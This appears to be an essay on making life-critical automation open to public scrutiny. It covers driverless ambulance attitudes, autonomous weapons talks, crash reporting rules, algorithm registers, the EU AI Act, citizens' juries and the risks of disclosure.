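*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey of 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, who could one day work in driverless ambulances. The staff imagined a near future in which driverless vehicles were common and an ambulance's crew did not have to touch the wheel or pedals. On emergency runs, they trusted the ambulance less than on ordinary ones, were less willing to ride in it, felt more anxious and expected it to do less for safety.

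The staff's caution about driverless ambulances resembles people's aversion to autopilots, which was found to be strongest in fog. In both cases, trust falls as the stakes rise. But autoland has a proven advantage in fog, whereas nobody has shown that a driverless ambulance would be better than a trained driver at passing through red lights. Ten of the staff mentioned the difficulties of emergency driving, such as other road users behaving unpredictably, so their caution may be good professional judgement.

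The survey was small, and only one of its 34 respondents had ridden in a self-driving vehicle such as a Waymo. Every question about ordinary driving came before the matching question about emergencies, which may have encouraged respondents to contrast the two.

When asked who would be most responsible for a crash on an emergency run, 19 of the 34 people chose the crew on board, 9 chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and 6 chose the fire department. For ordinary runs, 21 chose the crew. The 18 people who chose the crew both times assigned it about 85% of the responsibility on average, even though the crew in the scenario did not have to drive.

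These staff would put themselves in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person with little control over an automated system is blamed for its failure. Perhaps they feel responsible for everything that happens on a call. The questionnaire left out how the crash happened and whether the crew could have prevented it, so some staff may have imagined a crew that failed to step in. One participant would refuse to switch on the automated driving if a crash might then be blamed on the person at the wheel. Putting a person beside the machine may therefore reassure the public but give that person a good reason to oppose its use.

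### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners opposed them long before armies could use them widely, and the international campaign Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, but their use is not yet widespread.

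The early opposition is easy to explain. A weapon's purpose is to harm people, and its targets do not share its owner's interests. Films had given the public a vivid picture of machines that kill, and established organisations were ready to campaign against them. In the 2020 survey by Horowitz and colleagues, weapons had the lowest support of the four technologies, at 2.03 out of 4. Support rose to 2.31 for a military mission of high importance, so even objections to weapons depended on what people thought the machine was for.

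This attention has not produced binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a treaty to start by the end of 2026, and seven countries proposed starting them. By the middle of a conference in Geneva that November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the talks took place under a weapons convention with 128 member countries, any of which can block a decision.

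The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had rejected the word "negotiate". The agreement does not settle what the accord will contain or whether it will be legally binding.

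## Ways to bring life-critical automation under public scrutiny

Unlike autonomous weapons, most automated systems already operate under detailed rules, but few people outside the relevant industries read them. Proposals for greater public involvement often do not distinguish between making people comfortable with a system and enabling them to question it.

These aims can conflict. Describing a pilot and autopilot as a team made people feel safer about landing in fog without informing them how often the equipment fails. Someone who reads the German investigators' report on the Munich runway accident may feel less safe, but could then ask an airline whether its crews tell controllers when they plan to land automatically. A more useful test of any measure is whether outsiders could use it to find a fault, or challenge a rule, that the people running the system had missed or kept quiet about.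 Comfort is a poor test because a company can increase it just by choosing better words.

### Telling people at the point of use

The simplest measure is to tell people that a machine is making the decision. An airline could announce an automatic landing, and a hospital could explain to each patient who joins the liver transplant waiting list how the allocation score works.

The value of this depends on what people can do with the information. A passenger who hears the announcement ten minutes before landing can only worry. Sarah Meredith, who learned of the liver score by accident, could have asked about it much earlier if she had been told, though she would still have needed someone to answer her and a way to appeal. Telling bystanders that a defibrillator makes the decision might get more of them to use it.

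Nobody seems to have tested such notices on real passengers or patients. The experiments with imagined flights suggest that an announcement would make some people less comfortable, but that drawback doesn't justify keeping them ignorant. Notices also have to be accurate. Garmin's emergency autoland system announced "pilot incapacitation" while both pilots were conscious, and news reports quickly repeated the error.

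### Independent accident investigation

Under the rules of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, countries investigate air accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. They are supposed to publish a final report, if possible within a year. Investigators can examine the flight recorders and call on the manufacturer's engineers, so they learn things that passengers and journalists could not.

Public accident investigation has the best record of exposing faults. Investigators explained to the public why the collision-avoidance computers at Überlingen did not reverse their instructions, and how one bad sensor could activate MCAS on the 737 MAX. The rules on obeying collision-avoidance instructions are now much clearer than before Überlingen. After the MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA, though not to the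 public.

The main weakness of investigations is that they usually start only after people have died or nearly died. They can also be slow, as at Munich, where the report took seven years. And investigators do not look at every important event. They do not appear to have published anything on the first real use of Garmin's system, an event that caused no injuries.

Other fields have less of this kind of investigation. England has a body that investigates safety problems in health care, but it takes on only a few subjects. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving driverless vehicles without assigning blame. No investigator routinely checks whether a defibrillator correctly withheld a shock from someone who then died.

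### Compulsory crash reports

Since 2021 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required named companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For a driverless car, the company has five days to report a death, an injury that needs hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. It reports less serious crashes monthly. Since June 2025 it has not had to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hits its car and causes no more than $1,000 of damage.

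Anyone can download the reports, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used the companies' accounts of their crashes to check Waymo's safety record. But a company can ask to keep its account of a crash confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. Companies do not have to report how far their cars have driven, so no one can tell from the files alone whose cars crash more often per mile. Because of the change in June 2025, a later fall in reports would not prove that the cars had become safer.

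A bigger gap is that companies have to report only crashes. If a Waymo drives past a stopped school bus or into a closed freeway lane without hitting anything, the company doesn't have to report it, even though regulators' main worries about Waymo in 2026 were about such events. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near-misses because they would increase the burden on companies. It also uses complaints and news reports to decide what to investigate. Near-misses are hard to define, but passing a school bus with flashing red lights is not, and NHTSA could require reports of a few types of violation like this without asking for every close call.

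The regulator plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was also developing safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road.

Publishing failure data matters as much as reporting it, since doctors could not act on the Guidant failure figures that the FDA kept confidential. But some secrecy can encourage reporting. European airlines must report many incidents less serious than accidents, and regulators protect those reports so that crews will admit mistakes. That is a good reason to withhold a pilot's name, but a much weaker reason to withhold the failure rate of a company's device.

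### Public registers of algorithms

A register is meant to reveal systems before anything goes wrong. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record explains what the tool does, why the organisation uses it, what data it relies on and how people oversee it. The government made this compulsory for its departments in February 2024, through policy rather than law.

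Compliance was slow. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by January. More have appeared since, but the register does not cover private companies, so it leaves out systems such as a carmaker's braking software or an airliner's autopilot. Public bodies can also withhold details for reasons such as national security.

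Even a complete register would have limited value, because outsiders cannot test a formula from a written description. Meredith needed a surgeon's web calculator to see how the liver score treated patients like her. A register entry that linked to a working copy of the formula would let anyone do the same.

### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious attempt to regulate such systems in general. Companies that make "high-risk" AI will have to manage its risks, document how it works, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed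 them:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for the listed uses, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already on sale when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the design, not just the units already sold, so a manufacturer could keep selling new copies for years. It would still have to obey existing laws for that type of product, such as those on medical devices.

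From December 2027, the Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system in one of the listed uses makes, or helps to make, a decision about them. Makers will also have to enter most of these systems in a public database. A maker that believes its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk must still register it, but the amendment removed the requirement to publish a short summary of its reasons. The public will be able to see that a maker has claimed an exemption but not why, though officials can ask for the full assessment.

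The Act will do much less for the systems that people's lives have depended on longest. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover the collision-avoidance computer in airliners or MCAS. Aircraft and cars also remain under their own safety laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but that the existing aviation authorities stay in charge. Those requirements include giving clear information to the system's operator, here the airline, but not telling passengers or registering the system publicly. Officials will probably inspect aircraft systems more closely, which may well make aircraft safer but gives outsiders little new to examine.

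### Two citizens' juries

Citizens' juries give a small group of people time to use the information that all these measures provide. The organisers choose members of the public who together resemble the population, let them question experts for several days and ask them for a verdict.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the most relevant example. In February 2019, two groups of 18 people met for five days each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The organisers picked them from 451 applicants to match England's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to match national opinion about automated decisions. Each participant received £500 plus expenses. An independent panel checked the materials for bias.

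The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice case that involved judging whether someone would reoffend. For each they chose between three imaginary systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully, the second matched the expert and could explain them partly, and the third beat the expert but gave no explanation. The votes were:

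| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. Some were impressed by evidence that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Jurors gave explanations more weight in the other two cases, where a rejected job applicant could learn what to improve and an offender could challenge a biased judgement. Many also doubted that a job has a single best candidate, which made accuracy seem less important there.

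The published votes were taken after the discussions, so they don't show exactly how many people changed their minds. But before the juries met, 23 of the 36 had said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as the technology improved. Since 33 voted for the unexplained system in the kidney case, at least 20 of those 23 did too. Either the five days changed their general view, or people who dislike automation in general will accept it when they consider a particular use and its benefits.

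The choice of witnesses may have affected the result. In the medical cases, jurors heard from people close to the patients, including someone waiting for a kidney. In the other cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from applicants or defendants. Surveys have had similar results, though. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports that people wanted explanations most when the stakes were high or resources scarce, but those were also the cases where they would give up explanations for accuracy.

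A health service could follow the jurors' preference for accuracy and still open its systems to outside testing, so the verdict should not be read as support for secrecy. One juror said of the kidney case, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That fairly describes what the chosen patient needs, but Meredith was among those repeatedly passed over. The jurors were deciding whether the individual should get an explanation, which outside testing does not require. Researchers found the liver score's odd treatment of cancer by feeding it simulated patients, and they could have done the same with a system that explained nothing, provided they had access to it.

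Van der Veer and colleagues argue for rules that vary by field instead of a universal right to an explanation. Their results influenced guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, which had helped fund the juries. A jury is much more useful when it reports to a body with the power to act on its findings.

### Asking the public what a car should notice

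In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) tried to put public opinion directly into a driving system. The software that interprets a car's camera images calculates how likely each part of an image is to be road, a person, a vehicle and so on. It normally chooses the most likely label, so if it calculates a 51% chance of road and a 49% chance of a person, it chooses road.

That rule treats every mistake as equally bad. The alternative is to give each mistake a cost and choose the label with the lowest expected cost. In an example the researchers use, the software thinks that an object is 60% likely to be street and 40% likely to be a dog, and mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse:

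Expected cost of choosing "street" = 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

Expected cost of choosing "dog" = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The software therefore chooses "dog", although "street" is more likely. Somebody has to decide how serious each mistake is, so the researchers asked 520 people online. Participants saw street scenes and rated various mistakes on a scale from no worse than confusing a car with a bus to a million times worse. They were randomly asked to imagine themselves either as a passenger in the car or as someone outside it. Those imagining themselves as passengers rated mistaking a person for road about 55,000 times as bad as confusing a car with a bus, while those imagining themselves outside the car rated it about 320,000 times as bad.

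With the public's average costs, the software correctly labelled 94.3% of the image area that showed people, up from 91.8% under the usual rule. It also mislabelled more things as people, which in a real car could mean more needless braking. The software found slightly more of the people with the passengers' costs than with the outsiders' (94.6% against 93.7%), even though the outsiders had rated missing a person as worse. This is because the outsiders had also given higher costs to seeing a person who wasn't there, and only the ratio between the costs affects the software's choice.

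Participants could not have foreseen that, which is a good reason not to copy survey answers into a car's software. The researchers did not recommend this. They tested a single camera system, while real cars combine several kinds of sensor, and their volunteers may not represent the public. The study is more valuable for showing a choice that engineers may not realise they are making, since the standard rule also sets costs by making them all equal. A citizens' jury could see how each set of costs affects the number of missed pedestrians and false alarms before choosing a set.

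### Could more attention cost lives?

The strongest objection to these measures is that drawing attention to a machine's dangers may scare people into doing something more dangerous. The best-known evidence is Gigerenzer's *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), a study of American travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People flew less, and in the last three months of 2001 they drove 2.8% more than in the same months of 2000, compared with growth of 0.9% earlier in 2001. Driving grew most on rural interstate highways, which people use for long trips, and the increase faded after about a year.

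Gigerenzer compared fatal road crashes in the 12 months after the September 11 attacks with the average for 1996 to 2000, allowing for a slight rise that had begun before the attacks. There were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is about 1,595 extra deaths, six times the 256 deaths aboard the four hijacked aircraft.

Deaths rose and fell closely with driving, which makes the explanation plausible. Gigerenzer stressed that the figure is only an estimate. Others have put the toll as high as 2,300, but it is uncertain how much of it fear of flying caused, since new security checks also made flying less convenient. There were normally about 36,000 fatal crashes a year, so an extra 1,505 is an increase of roughly 4%, while driving rose only about 2 percentage points faster than usual. At average risk, the extra miles would explain about half of the extra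 crashes. Perhaps people under stress also drove less carefully.

This does little to support an argument against disclosure. Americans were reacting to a terrorist attack that killed some 3,000 people, not to a safety report or a register. Gigerenzer also wanted the public to have more information, and suggested telling people that driving about 12 miles is as likely to kill them as a nonstop flight. People do not always switch to something riskier, either. After bombs on Madrid's trains killed about 200 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes also fell.

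The danger therefore depends on what people would use instead. Passengers who distrusted the 737 MAX could fly on another airliner with little risk. Someone who gives up driverless taxis will probably travel with a human driver. By the insurance institute's figures, every 10 million miles that moved from Waymo to human drivers would add about 12 injury crashes, if the difference in crash rates held for those trips. That harm is serious enough to justify publishing a machine's failures alongside the record of the alternative, but it does not justify hiding them.

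The usual reply to the objection is that secrecy makes the eventual loss of trust worse. Boeing, Guidant and Cruise each faced a scandal over what they had concealed as well as over the original failure. But nobody can count the cases where the secret never came out. Surveys also offer little support for the reply, since Americans' fear of self-driving cars did not visibly rise after the Cruise affair. Cruise's concealment clearly damaged officials' trust in the company, but its effect on the wider public is much less certain.

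A better argument for disclosure, which does not depend on trust, is that people cannot weigh a risk they do not know about. Joshua Oukrop's doctors could not weigh the risk from his defibrillator while Guidant kept quiet about it.

### Who would carry the debate

Published information is of little use unless someone reads it and presses for answers. NHTSA's proposal to renew its crash reporting rules drew 14 comments from at most 11 people and organisations, since one man sent four. Very few people will read a notice about how companies report crashes, even though nearly everyone has heard of driverless cars.

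Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, complained in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the 2025 revision had dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report. It again supported compulsory reporting in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Groups like this have the patience for technical rules that most individuals lack.

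Journalists helped bring both Guidant's faulty defibrillators and the liver score to public attention. But reporters need a story with people in it, and after the Garmin landing hardly any asked how the system chooses an airport.

Pilots' unions know the equipment better than almost any other outsiders and can reach regulators easily. They also have jobs to protect, so their claims need checking but shouldn't be dismissed. Legislators have the greatest power to obtain documents, as Congress showed with Boeing. But they tend to use it after a disaster, and in the 1960s British parliamentarians mostly wanted automatic landing sooner.

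Patients' groups have the best record of challenging the rules themselves. The draft changes to the liver score addressed several of their complaints. The groups succeeded partly because people on a waiting list have a shared grievance and years to pursue it. People in cardiac arrest have neither, and the heart charities that might represent them are busy campaigning for more defibrillators.

Schools could reach everyone, but slowly. The European Union mentions a framework for teaching AI literacy to pupils, but the related legal duty concerns the staff of organisations that make or use AI, and employers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. First-aid lessons would be a practical place to start, because pupils who practise with a defibrillator could learn in a minute that the machine decides whether to shock and is sometimes wrong.

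A regulator could convene a citizens' jury for systems whose users will never organise. The jury might consider how many needless stops are acceptable to save one pedestrian, or how a defibrillator should balance missed shocks against unwarranted ones. Paying the 36 jurors in Manchester and Coventry cost only £18,900, not counting staff and witnesses. The regulator would also have to publish its reasons if it rejected the verdict. The transplant service does not seem to have done this when it kept the five-year limit over patients' objections.
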